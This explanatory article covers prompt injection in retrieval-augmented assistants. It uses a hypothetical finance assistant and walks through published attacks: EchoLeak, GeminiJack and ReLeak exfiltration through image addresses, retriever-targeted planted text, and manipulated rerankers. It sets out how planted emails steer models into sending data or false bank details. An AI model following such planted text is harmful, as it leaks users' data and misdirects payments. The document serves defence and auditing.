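# Keeping instructions and retrieved text apart in retrieval-augmented generation

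## How retrieved text and instructions come to share one prompt

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question and adds them to a large language model's prompt before the model answers. Without retrieval, the model can draw only on its training data, which goes out of date and leaves out private files. Where that data has gaps, the model often produces a plausible but wrong answer. Researchers at Facebook AI Research introduced RAG in 2020 to ease these problems, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks and defences.

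The retrieved documents often come from outsiders such as suppliers, customers or strangers on the web. The system should use their text only as information, but RAG puts it in the same prompt as the operator's instructions and the user's request. This makes it hard to maintain channel separation, which means keeping the instructions a system may follow apart from the text it should only use as information.

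### From a stored document to an answer

As a hypothetical example, an accounts assistant serves the finance office of a mid-sized firm. It answers questions using a shared folder of supplier invoices and a shared mailbox that anyone outside the firm can email. It keeps short notes between sessions. Its payment tool drafts a payment when given a payee, an account number and an amount.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each invoice and email into passages, called chunks. Mu and colleagues describe a trade-off in chunk size, since large chunks scatter the model's attention and small ones break up the meaning. A one-page invoice might become two passages, one with the items and one with the payment terms and bank details. Separated from the letterhead, the second may no longer identify the supplier unless the software adds the sender's name. An embedding model then turns each passage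 into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. An index stores the vectors with pointers back to the text.

Now Maria, who works in the finance office, asks what the firm owes Harlow Paper for September. The retriever embeds her question and compares the result with the stored vectors. A common measure is cosine similarity, which for a question vector *q* and a passage vector *d* is

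cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Many systems combine this with keyword search, which is better at finding exact strings such as invoice numbers. Suppose the retriever keeps the twenty best passages. A reranker, usually a second model that compares each passage with the question more closely, then cuts the twenty to four. Both steps score how well a passage matches the question without checking who wrote it or whether it is true, so a stranger's email about Harlow Paper can rank as high as a genuine invoice.

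Next, ordinary code assembles the prompt by joining the operator's standing instructions, any notes from earlier sessions, Maria's question and the four passages. The model answers that one invoice, for £1,840, is due on 31 October. Maria asks the assistant to prepare the payment. The model writes a structured request that names the payment tool, the payee, the amount and the account number it found in the invoice passage. Software outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, and the model tells Maria that the draft is ready. When the session closes, another model call stores a note that Maria handles the Harlow Paper account.

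The system worked correctly here, even though an outsider's text determined where the money would go, because the account number had to come from the invoice. A RAG system would be useless if retrieved text could not influence its output, so the text cannot simply be isolated completely.

### One sequence of tokens

A developer sees a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content, but the model receives a single sequence. *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide for users of the Transformers software library, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens" (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes as numbers). A template turns each role into a marker and joins the markers and contents in order.

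The markers are a convention that each model learns in training. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models that use different markers, though both are built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. If the template leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it, because the model is continuing a text and the role labels are part of that text.

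OpenAI's guide to the harmony response format, which its open-weight gpt-oss models use, includes a full example in which a user asks about the weather and the model calls a weather function. By the time the model answers, its input is a single string containing the system message, the developer's instructions, the tool definitions, the user's question, the model's earlier reasoning, its function call and the function's reply. The reply's header gives the tool's name in place of a role. The markers that separate the parts of the string are reserved tokens with their own IDs, but the words between them come from the same vocabulary no matter who wrote them. In the accounts assistant, a supplier's whole email can sit between two of these markers.

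The label may be even less informative than that. The first edition of the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, described the user role as carrying input from end users or as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model" (OpenAI, 2024). A developer who used the role as a catch-all would put Maria's question and the supplier's email under one label, and the model would have to tell them apart by wording and punctuation.

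### What a database does differently

SQL injection is a similar, older problem. A carelessly written web application builds a database command by pasting a visitor's input into the command's text. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL, the language of the command, can then end the intended command and begin another.

The standard fix is the parameterised query. The program sends a command with a blank in it, such as one to fetch the amounts on all invoices from supplier *blank*, and sends the supplier's name separately. The engine parses the command before it fills in the name, so it can only look the name up, whatever characters the name contains.

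Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, hoped for the same thing in language models, with one parameter for the instructions and others for named blocks of data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model, text-davinci-edit-001, already accepted instruction and input separately but still followed text planted in the input. By April 2023 Willison judged the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to implement on the current architecture.

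In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. It argues that comparing the two attacks misleads security staff into expecting a similar cure. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and no step in that process separates commands from data. Training a model to prioritise instructions, marking the data and scanning for attacks all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. He recommends limiting what a model can do when an attack succeeds, and avoiding language models altogether where the remaining risk is intolerable.

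This argument is based on how the models work and doesn't give a failure rate. It would apply equally to a model that follows planted instructions half the time and to one that follows them once in ten thousand attempts. But it does weaken the case for any design that relies on the prompt to separate instructions from data as reliably as a parameterised query does.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

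On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted to GPT-3 for translation overrode the instruction to translate it, even when the prompt warned the model that this might happen. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day, although the phrase had appeared on Twitter that May. Goodside's examples were direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) gave the name "indirect prompt injection" to the case that matters most for RAG, in which a third party plants text in material that the model later reads, intending to change what the system does without the user suspecting anything.

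Greshake and colleagues built a chat application on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with tools for search, web pages, email, an address book and a simple memory, all of which returned content prepared for the test. They also attacked a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, by hiding instructions in the comments of a local web page that the browser's sidebar passed to the model. The planted instructions steered the model, usually for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat ended a session when a user typed known jailbreak prompts, but it accepted the same kind of text from a page. In the test application, one email led the model to forward the injection to the user's contacts. In another test, the model saved part of the attack to its memory, and the attack influenced it again when the user started a new session and asked it to read back the last conversation. GitHub Copilot, which completes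 program code, was harder to steer, and the injections lost much of their effect in larger projects.

Those demonstrations used systems from early 2023 and did not include success rates, so they establish that the route exists but are weak evidence of how often attacks through it succeed against today's models. The list of carriers has grown since. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes documents, emails, code repositories, tool results and retrieved items among them.

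Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. The difference matters for the accounts assistant because drafting payments is its job and breaks no safety rule. Even a model with excellent refusal training has no obvious reason to refuse to draft a payment that injected text requests.

### Who may direct the system

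The main defense on the model's side is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks system instructions above the user's and the user's above anything in retrieved text. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) after observing that models often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as a stranger's. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

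Under the rule proposed by Wallace and colleagues, a model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones, which they call *aligned*. If a user asks for last night's basketball score, a web page's instruction to click for the score is aligned. An instruction that opposes the higher-ranked ones, or has nothing to do with them, is *misaligned*, and the model should ignore it or, failing that, refuse. For web browsing and tool use, they assumed for simplicity that every instruction in the results was misaligned. They planted instructions in search results and trained the model to answer as if the planted text were absent. They did not extend this to all lower-ranked text, because a model that never followed such instructions would be much less useful.

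OpenAI has kept the principle. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 edition, quotes a default rule that treats instructions inside quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as information rather than commands. The 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, and the higher level prevails when instructions conflict. OpenAI's harmony format ranks five roles, with tools at the bottom. Outside OpenAI, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses five levels. Its training method requires a wider margin between the right and wrong responses when the conflicting levels are further apart.

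All these schemes rank text by its role label, which stands in for the two things a designer cares about, provenance and authority. Provenance is the record of who wrote the text and how it arrived, and authority is what the text should be allowed to cause given who wrote it. In Maria's session, the labels only partly match the text's provenance and authority.

| Text in the prompt | Who wrote it | Likely role label | What it may cause |
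|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The firm's developer | System or developer | Set the assistant's tasks and its use of tools |
| The request | Maria | User | Start a search, an answer or a draft payment |
| Invoice passage | Harlow Paper | Tool or user | Supply an amount and a due date |
| Email in the shared mailbox | Anyone who has the address | Tool or user | Supply claims that need checking |
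| Notes from earlier sessions | A model, working from all of the above | System or user | No more than the texts behind each note |

The labels mislead most in the last row. Suppose a stranger's email claims that Harlow Paper has changed banks. A model call summarises the mailbox, the summary presents the change as fact, and a note carries it into next month's session under the system label. This is laundering, in which a step drops the provenance of outside text, so that the text later passes for the user's or the system's own. It can happen during compaction, when a model replaces a long conversation with a summary, or during memory consolidation, when short notes are written for later sessions. The attacker doesn't need to forge a label, because the system's own software attaches it.

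Training a model to respect the hierarchy makes such a mistake more harmful. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), providers deliberately train models to follow privileged roles, and ordinary training data reinforces this because the model in recorded conversations nearly always follows the system prompt. The more strongly a model has learned to do this, the more influence it gives to any text under a privileged label. So a developer who adopts a model with a stronger hierarchy has more reason to check what the software puts under the system label.

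### Three ways the separation fails

The most obvious failure is that the system obeys an injected instruction. Maria asks only for a list of unpaid invoices, but an email in the shared mailbox contains an instruction to draft a payment to another company, and the assistant drafts it. The instruction hierarchy addresses this case directly because her request conflicts with the email and outranks it.

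Injected data can do harm without containing any instruction. The email contains a new, false account number for Harlow Paper, and when Maria asks the assistant to pay the September invoice, it uses that number. The hierarchy doesn't prevent this because no instructions conflict. According to Mu and colleagues, a planted falsehood must meet two conditions. It must resemble the expected question closely enough for the retriever to select it, and once in the prompt it must be misleading enough to override what the model learned in training. The second condition gives well-known facts some protection, but it hardly protects a supplier's bank details, which the model can get only from retrieved text. A dependable check requires a record that outsiders cannot write to, such as the firm's own register of suppliers.

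An assistant can mistake retrieved text for the user's instructions even when there is no attacker. Business documents are full of harmless imperatives, such as an invoice's instructions to pay within thirty days, quote a reference and send confirmation to a given address. If Maria asks for a summary of the invoice, the assistant can mistake the request for payment for hers and draft a payment. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that retrieved text had accidentally triggered unwanted behaviour. A scanner that looks for malicious text will correctly pass the invoice, because the text is genuine. The designer also can't train the model to disregard every imperative it retrieves, since Maria may next ask when the payment to Harlow Paper is due, and the answer is in the sentence that tells her to pay.

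## Listing the paths by which outside text enters

Because the assistant has to read text like that invoice, its builder can't keep outsiders' words out of the prompt, but can find out where they enter. So the first task for anyone who builds or audits a RAG system is to list every place where text enters the prompt of any model call. Sasi Levi, a researcher at the security firm Noma Security, told SC Media that detecting indirect prompt injection requires inspecting every source that feeds the model's context, including tool outputs.

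Published research offers few tested methods for controlling what enters the index. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 studies. Of the 64 that mainly present attacks, 42 describe planting content before retrieval begins. Of the 56 that mainly present defences, only 4 describe defences that act at that point, for example by checking a document's provenance. The survey counted each study once, by its main mechanism, and a defence later in the pipeline can still stop planted text.

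### What to record for each entry

The most important thing to record is which people can write the text, rather than where it is stored. Maria's firm may let only staff save files in the invoice folder, but staff save what suppliers send them, so suppliers write most of the text in it. The next thing to record is the role label the text arrives under, because a model trained on the instruction hierarchy gives some labels more weight than others.

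The inventory should also name every model call that reads the entry. An invoice passage goes to the reranker, the answering model, and perhaps the model that writes the session notes. Planted text can affect any of them. Cleanup depends on knowing where the text is stored. If the firm deletes a malicious email from the mailbox, its passages may remain in the index, and so may any session note that a model wrote from it.

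The last item is what actions can follow, which depends on the permissions of the person asking, regardless of who wrote the text. A stranger has no access to the firm's payment tool, but when Maria asks a question and the model reads the stranger's email, the tool is available in her session.

The system's configuration lists its data sources but rarely shows which fields of each source end up in a prompt. It is better to log the exact input to every model call for a few days and trace each piece of text to its source. An auditor can also put a different harmless string in each field that an outsider can fill, such as a subject line, file name or document title, and then search the logged prompts for those strings. Any string found in a call that nobody had listed reveals a path missing from the inventory.

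### Entries that are easy to miss

Maria sees an invoice as a page on her screen, while the model receives whatever text an extractor took from the file. In an account of its own defences, Microsoft mentions that instructions can be hidden from the user with white text on a white background or with non-printing characters. If the extractor discards colour, size and position, hidden text looks like the rest of the invoice in its output. An auditor can find the hidden text by comparing that output with the text that character recognition reads from an image of the same page. Injections don't have to be hidden, though, and Microsoft notes that even a plain text file can carry one.

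Character recognition is a separate path. A scanned invoice contains no text until software reads the image, and the system then indexes the result like typed text. Microsoft also lists audio and video as paths for models that accept them.

Titles, file names and other metadata enter with retrieved passages because software often attaches them to each one. The sender of an attachment chooses its file name. Metadata can also pass through systems that people don't usually think of as document stores. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a case found by the security firm Check Point. ChatGPT ran code for different accounts in containers that could not communicate directly, but all of them could reach one internal store of software packages, attach properties to its items and read properties written by other accounts' containers. In Check Point's demonstration,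 a prompt or shared conversation first led the victim's ChatGPT to look in the store. ChatGPT then followed the instructions it found there, fetched email data from the victim's Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session. OpenAI has closed this path.

Outside text can also enter through logs and histories. A server's log records parts of every request it receives, so anyone who can reach the server can add text to its log. Tenable, a security company, showed that planted log entries could carry instructions into Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, and that an attacker who manipulated a user's Chrome search history could influence Gemini's personalised search. Google has fixed both flaws.

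Outside text can also enter through a link. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis published SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search that began with a crafted link. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Varonis calls the first weakness "Parameter-to-Prompt" because the software passed part of the link into the prompt. According to The Next Web, ordinary filters were unlikely to flag the link because it led to a genuine microsoft.com address. Microsoft has patched the flaw. This path deserves special attention because text from a link can take the place of the user's question, where the instruction hierarchy gives it more authority than a retrieved document.

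Tool descriptions also need a row. A model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, which the software usually places near the developer's instructions. If an outside company hosts the payment tool and edits its description, the assistant's prompt changes without anyone at Maria's firm touching it.

The remaining omissions come from inside the organisation. In a shared index, one person's upload can appear in another person's session, so the list of writers must include everyone who can upload and everyone whose files they upload. The system's own earlier outputs also return as input. Suppose the assistant drafts a reply that quotes a supplier's email, and Maria sends it from the firm's address. A copy stays in the shared mailbox. If the index covers sent mail, the supplier's words can be retrieved months later as if the firm had written them, which is laundering even without a model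 summarising the text.

### Planted instructions on the open web

The accounts assistant reads only the firm's files and mail, but many RAG systems also search the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted planted instructions in about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The sample contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

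They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions and found 27,860 matches. Many were in tutorials, news stories or code samples that only discussed prompt injection, so two reviewers checked the matches, labelling similar ones in groups. The reviewers accepted every match in an HTTP header, a field that a server sends with a page, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages per million. More than half of the matches were false alarms, so screening documents by phrase alone could flag many harmless ones.

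Site operators placed 81% of these instructions on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that others had posted, such as job advertisements, and under 2% were in users' comments. To study the instructions' aims, Khodayari and colleagues added instructions found through two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 on 2,042 hosts. An instruction could have several aims.

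| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it output random text | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

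Many of the instructions came from site owners resisting automated collection of their content. Attempts at theft, which would worry a firm most, were very rare. About 87% of the instructions were hidden from human visitors. Roughly half of all the instructions were in HTTP headers, which never reach the model if the loader keeps only the page's text.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow such instructions. They took 100 of them, each on its original page, and asked 13 models to summarise each page in each of four input formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, compared with 1.1% on HTML and 0.2% on raw server responses. Small models reached 8% on plain text. The researchers attribute the higher rate on plain text to the loss of the tags and styling that would show a passage was hidden. This is relevant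 to RAG because many loaders convert pages to plain text before indexing them. But the difference between formats is partly due to failed runs. About a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw ones failed, largely because the input was too long for the model. In six runs, the model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

The count is a lower bound because the method misses unfamiliar wording, most other languages, text inside images, pages behind a login and pages that a site shows only to AI agents. It also can't detect injected data, such as a false account number, because the data contains no suspicious phrase. Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, so activity may also have grown since the count.

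Even a complete count of the instructions on the web would be little help in judging what might reach Maria's mailbox. Most of the instructions were fixed text aimed at any crawler, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. A fraudster who wants the firm's money can instead write instructions specifically for its assistant and email them to an address the assistant reads.

### Three failures in assistants that search company data

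Security researchers have shown that targeted text can exploit deployed products. The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. The researchers who found the flaw reported it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). "Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to open or click anything the attacker sent.

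The attack began with an email from outside the company. When an employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the retriever could select the email. The planted text then directed the model to put sensitive data from its context into the address of an image, and the employee's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image. Microsoft had a classifier to block injections before they reached the model, but it let the email through because the wording seemed to address a human reader. Ravia writes that the boundary between text from outside the organisation and data from inside it failed. The email should not have been able to make the model use internal data, and administrators had no setting that would have prevented it from doing so.

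Aim Labs, the research group that found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the public report followed on 11 June. The vulnerability record, CVE-2025-32711 in the GCVE database, lists the product without a version number, as expected for a service that Microsoft runs itself. Aim Labs demonstrated a working attack but presented no evidence of theft. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. A later case study, Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), also lists no exploitation outside research, but it cites Aim Labs for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

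GeminiJack affected Google's Gemini Enterprise in much the same way. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, an attacker could plant instructions in a shared document, calendar event or email. When an employee's routine search retrieved them, Gemini searched the other company data that the employee could see and put the results into an image address. Noma Security, which found the flaw in June 2025, placed the failure at the boundary between user-controlled content and the model's processing of instructions. Once the administrator had chosen the data sources, every employee's query could draw on all of them.

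Google fixed the flaw by changing how Gemini Enterprise and a related product, Vertex AI Search, work with their retrieval and indexing systems, and by separating the two products completely. Noma demonstrated the attack on video. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, in *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), classes the event as a hazard because nobody had reported harm before the fix. But the monitor bases its ratings on news coverage, and its note on another article about the same flaw refers to direct harm, so it is weak evidence of whether the flaw caused harm.

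In December 2026 the researchers behind EchoLeak, by then at Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that an email from outside was again enough, and that Microsoft's injection protections again failed to stop it. As with EchoLeak, Copilot did not reliably distinguish untrusted content from legitimate instructions. One attack sent data out through an image address that Bing fetched, another through links in documents that Copilot generated, and the third through the environment where Copilot runs code.

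Microsoft patched one of these flaws in September 2026 and the other two in November. When Cato published its report, only CVE-2026-78501, the flaw in the code environment, had a full public record, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. Cato knew of no affected customers, so ReLeak is also a demonstration.

Those who found the three flaws sell security products, and the affected vendors have an interest in reporting that nobody was harmed. Neither side has published a measured success rate for these attacks, so builders can't tell from these cases how often such an email would work. But the two Copilot cases show that an attack could still enter by email more than a year after the first repair, so a patch notice doesn't justify removing an entry from the inventory.

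### The accounts assistant's inventory

The table below is the inventory for Maria's assistant. The answering model reads text from every path, so the fourth column lists only the other language model calls that read it. The "note writer" is the model call that stores notes when a session closes.

| Entry | Who can write it | Role label | Other model calls | Where copies stay | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
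| Standing instructions | The firm's developer | System or developer | None | Code repository | Any use of the tools |
| Maria's question | Maria, and the author of anything she pastes | User | Reranker, note writer | Chat history | A search, an answer or a draft payment |
| A link that opens the assistant with a question filled in | Anyone who can send Maria a link | User | Reranker, note writer | Chat history | The same as for her own question |
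| Invoice text, including hidden text and text read from scans | Suppliers, and staff who save files | Tool or user | Reranker, note writer | Folder, index | The payee, amount and account number in a draft |
| File names, titles and metadata | Whoever created or renamed the file | Tool or user | Reranker | Folder, index | A passage credited to the wrong supplier |
| Incoming email, with its subject line and sender's name | Anyone who has the address | Tool or user | Reranker, mailbox summariser, note writer | Mailbox, index, summaries | False bank details in an answer or a draft |
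| Sent replies with quoted text | Staff and the assistant, quoting outsiders | Tool or user | Reranker, mailbox summariser, note writer | Mailbox, index, summaries | The same, under the firm's own address |
| The payment tool's description | The company that supplies the tool | System or developer | None | Tool settings | The choice of tool and the values sent to it |
| The payment tool's results | The tool, repeating names and references that suppliers chose | Tool | Note writer | Chat history, payment records | Further tool calls |
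| Notes from earlier sessions | The note writer, drawing on any row above | System or user | Note writer | Notes store | Any action in a later session |

The urgent rows are those where an outsider can write the text and a payment can follow. The firm can easily remove some of these paths. It can turn off links that fill in a question, or at least make Maria press a key before the assistant acts on one. It can leave sent mail out of the index, or strip the quoted text before indexing it. Other rows need a correction. For example, if notes arrive under the system label, the developer can change that label without retraining anything.

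Each new data source, extractor or tool can add a row, so whoever approves such a change should update the table at the same time.

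## Selecting and screening the passages the model will read

Some of the risky rows in that inventory have to stay, but an email in the index isn't yet in the prompt. Planted text has to get through three steps before it can do harm. The retriever must select it, the reranker must keep it among the few passages it passes on, and the answering model must act on it. Each step matters only if the one before it succeeded, so the chance of success is a product of conditional probabilities:

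P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(passed on | retrieved) × P(acted on | passed on)

The vertical bar means "given that". Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, measured all three steps. In one test, they altered product listings by adding override text, which is an instruction to favour a listing regardless of its contents. They then ran 200 shopping queries. A keyword retriever still returned the altered listing for 101 of the queries. The reranker passed it on in 31 of those 101 cases, and the model recommended the product in 24 of those 31.

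0.505 × 0.307 × 0.774 ≈ 0.12

The attack succeeded for 12% of all the queries, but in 77% of the cases where the text reached the answering model.

A 12% chance of success is substantial if the attacker can try again. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. Real attempts are not independent, since similar emails tend to fail for the same reason, but sending another takes almost no effort.

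### How much retrieval and reranking filter out

Earlier tests of these attacks mostly used a fixed context, in which researchers put the attacked document among the candidates by hand. Yin and colleagues compared this with the whole pipeline, where they altered the document, rebuilt the index and let the retriever choose the candidates. They tested two retrievers, one based on keywords and one on embeddings, each with 200 queries from a public collection of Amazon product searches. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, reranked ten listings and kept five, then recommended three of those.

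The tests covered seven attacks. One was the override text. Three used a language model to write and refine the planted text, which took the form of a fake review, fake buying advice or pressure to recommend the product. The last three used the target model's internals to search for strings of tokens that would promote a product. Each attack was applied to listings that the reranker had originally placed sixth or tenth, all of which the pipeline would have dropped without the attack.

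The figures below are averages over the two retrievers. The fixed-context columns include the reranker.

| Attack | Retrieved, from rank 10 | Success from rank 10, fixed context | Success from rank 10, whole pipeline | Success from rank 6, fixed context | Success from rank 6, whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override text | 59% | 44% | 15% | 45% | 29% |
| Fake review | 92% | 55% | 47% | 58% | 66% |
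| Fake buying advice | 95% | 50% | 54% | 56% | 70% |
| Pressure to recommend | 88% | 57% | 40% | 56% | 56% |
| Token strings (three attacks) | 75% | 2% | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| All seven | 80% | 30% | 23% | 33% | 33% |

The retriever did not return about a fifth of the attacked documents at rank 10. Override text did worst because it is unrelated to the shopper's query and so weakened the listing's match to it. The fake buying advice stayed close to the query's wording, so the retriever scored it higher.

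Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overstated the danger. Their figures support this for override text and, more weakly, for listings at rank 10. At rank 6, however, the attacks' average success rate was the same in the whole pipeline as in the fixed context, and two of the attacks succeeded more often in the pipeline. The token strings are also poor evidence for the conclusion, because they had already failed in the fixed context.

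With retrieval held fixed, adding a reranker raised the attacks' average success rate by 16.5 percentage points, because it moved the attacked listing up the list that the answering model read. Cutting that list from ten passages to five lowered the rate by 4.6 points. The reranker added 25.5 points for the override text and the three attacks written by a model, but only 4.5 for the token strings.

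These rates don't transfer directly to an accounts assistant. Yin and colleagues used a single 8-billion-parameter model, which they chose partly because it was known to be vulnerable, and they tested only product search. Their pipeline had no query rewriting, memory or tools. They counted an attack as successful if the product's title appeared among the recommendations, so a persuasive fake review could succeed without the model obeying any instruction.

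### Text written for the retriever

Most of the attacks in that study targeted the models that read the listings, and how well they did in retrieval was largely a side effect. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) targeted the retriever in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. They split the planted text into two parts, one that carries the instruction and a short one that only serves to get the whole text retrieved. Their attacker can add only one item to the collection and can't read the rest of it, but can send text to the embedding model and see the resulting vectors.

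The experiments tested whether the planted item reached the top five results for 100 queries from each of 11 public collections, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. Without the retrieval part, it never did. A retrieval part of five to ten tokens was enough for it to do so almost always in seven of the collections. In the two hardest collections, it took about 15 tokens for the success rate to pass 80%. On a collection of financial questions, the attack worked almost every time against eight embedding models, including commercial ones. Producing the text cost as little as $0.21 per target query.

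The attack's success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the query, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. In the cases hardest for the attacker, the fifth-best genuine document had a cosine similarity to the query of about 0.82, compared with 0.75 where the attack succeeded in the same collection. A supplier with hundreds of genuine emails in Maria's mailbox is therefore harder to impersonate in retrieval than one that has sent a single invoice.

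In work presented at the USENIX Security conference, Chang and colleagues also tested what happened after retrieval. They built email assistants on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and gave them one Enron employee's mail. They asked ten common questions, repeating each test five times, and the planted email reached the top five results in at least 98% of cases. In 98% of runs, the assistant then sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts. A single assistant ran a script that stole login keys in only 2% of runs, while a team of agents did so in 80%. Because retrieval was almost certain, the outcome depended on the last factor in the product, which varied widely with the task and the system's design. Newer models may give very different values for that factor, but a better answering model would not stop the retriever from selecting the planted text.

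The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Yin and colleagues altered listings that already ranked in the top ten, so even clumsy override text often survived. Chang and colleagues started with text unrelated to the query, which needed help to be retrieved at all. They tested only embedding search and acknowledge that adding keyword search or a reranker might weaken the attack. Their attacker must also anticipate the question and know or guess the embedding model. Text built for one small Qwen embedding model reached the top five in only 10% of cases when the retriever used an OpenAI model.

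The attacker's task is easier with the accounts assistant than in either study. Anyone can guess that the finance office will ask what it owes Harlow Paper, and an email about Harlow Paper's invoices is relevant to that question without any special tokens. An auditor assessing a source that outsiders can write to should therefore assume that the planted text will be retrieved. If the other two steps look safe under that assumption, the system's safety doesn't depend on the text going unretrieved.

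### The reranker reads untrusted text too

A reranker based on a language model receives the question and the candidate passages in one prompt. It has the same difficulty as the answering model in telling instructions from data, and it processes the planted text first. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the group that ran the pipeline tests, measured how often these attacks succeed against such models.

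The researchers had each model choose the most relevant passage from a small group. They then planted one of two fixed texts in a passage it had not chosen and asked again. One text was an instruction to pick that passage, and the other redefined what counted as relevant. In a separate test, they measured the quality of a full ranking with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is highest when the most relevant passages come first. The table shows how often the models switched when choosing between two passages, with the planted text at the end.

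| Reranker | Switched, first text | Switched, second text | Ranking quality, clean | Ranking quality, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 8% | 0.718 | 0.256 |
| Qwen3-14B | 90% | 98% | 0.746 | 0.193 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 0.729 | 0.144 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) | 4% | 3% | 0.695 | 0.700 |

Keyword search without a reranker scored 0.506, which is better than the attacked rerankers did. The quality test is a worst case, though, because the researchers planted text in every irrelevant candidate, and few attackers could add text to that much of an index.

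Larger models were generally easier to manipulate, with exceptions such as the smallest Qwen model, which switched almost every time for the first text. Flan-T5 resisted manipulation. The researchers suggest that its encoder-decoder design, which reads the whole input in both directions before writing anything, helps. Its ranking quality was about 0.05 lower than that of the best model in the table. That seems acceptable for a system that reads strangers' email, but every model received the same two texts, so nobody knows how Flan-T5 would do against text written specifically to manipulate it. The model also couldn't produce a valid ordering of a whole list, so it has to compare passages in pairs or small sets.

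The order of the input also affects the results. In their pipeline study, Yin and colleagues moved attacked listings between the sixth and tenth places. The reranker favoured them in tenth place, while the answering model favoured them in sixth. A listing with override text, originally tenth, reached the reranker's top three 66% of the time when placed tenth and 31% when placed sixth. An auditor can run the same swap without access to the model's internals. If a passage's final rank changes greatly with its place in the input, the reranker is responding to something other than relevance.

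Software can limit what a manipulated reranker does. The reranker needs no tools, and the code that reads its output should accept only the ID numbers of passages the reranker was given. Planted text can then change the order of the passages, but it can't send new instructions to the answering model through the reranker's output.

### Restricting writers and sources

Keeping outsiders from writing to the index is the measure that depends least on a model's judgement. The restriction has to be strict, because the attack by Chang and colleagues needed only one item among millions. Halving the number of people who can add documents achieves little if one of those left is hostile.

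Maria's firm has to accept invoices written by suppliers, but it can split the index into two parts. One would hold invoices that staff have matched to an order, and the other the shared mailbox. When Maria asks about a payment, ordinary code would restrict the search to the first part before calculating any similarity scores. A stranger's email then can't be retrieved for that question, however well it matches. The assistant would search the mailbox only when she asks about correspondence. The code must take each document's source from the system that received it, since the sender of an email can claim to be anyone.

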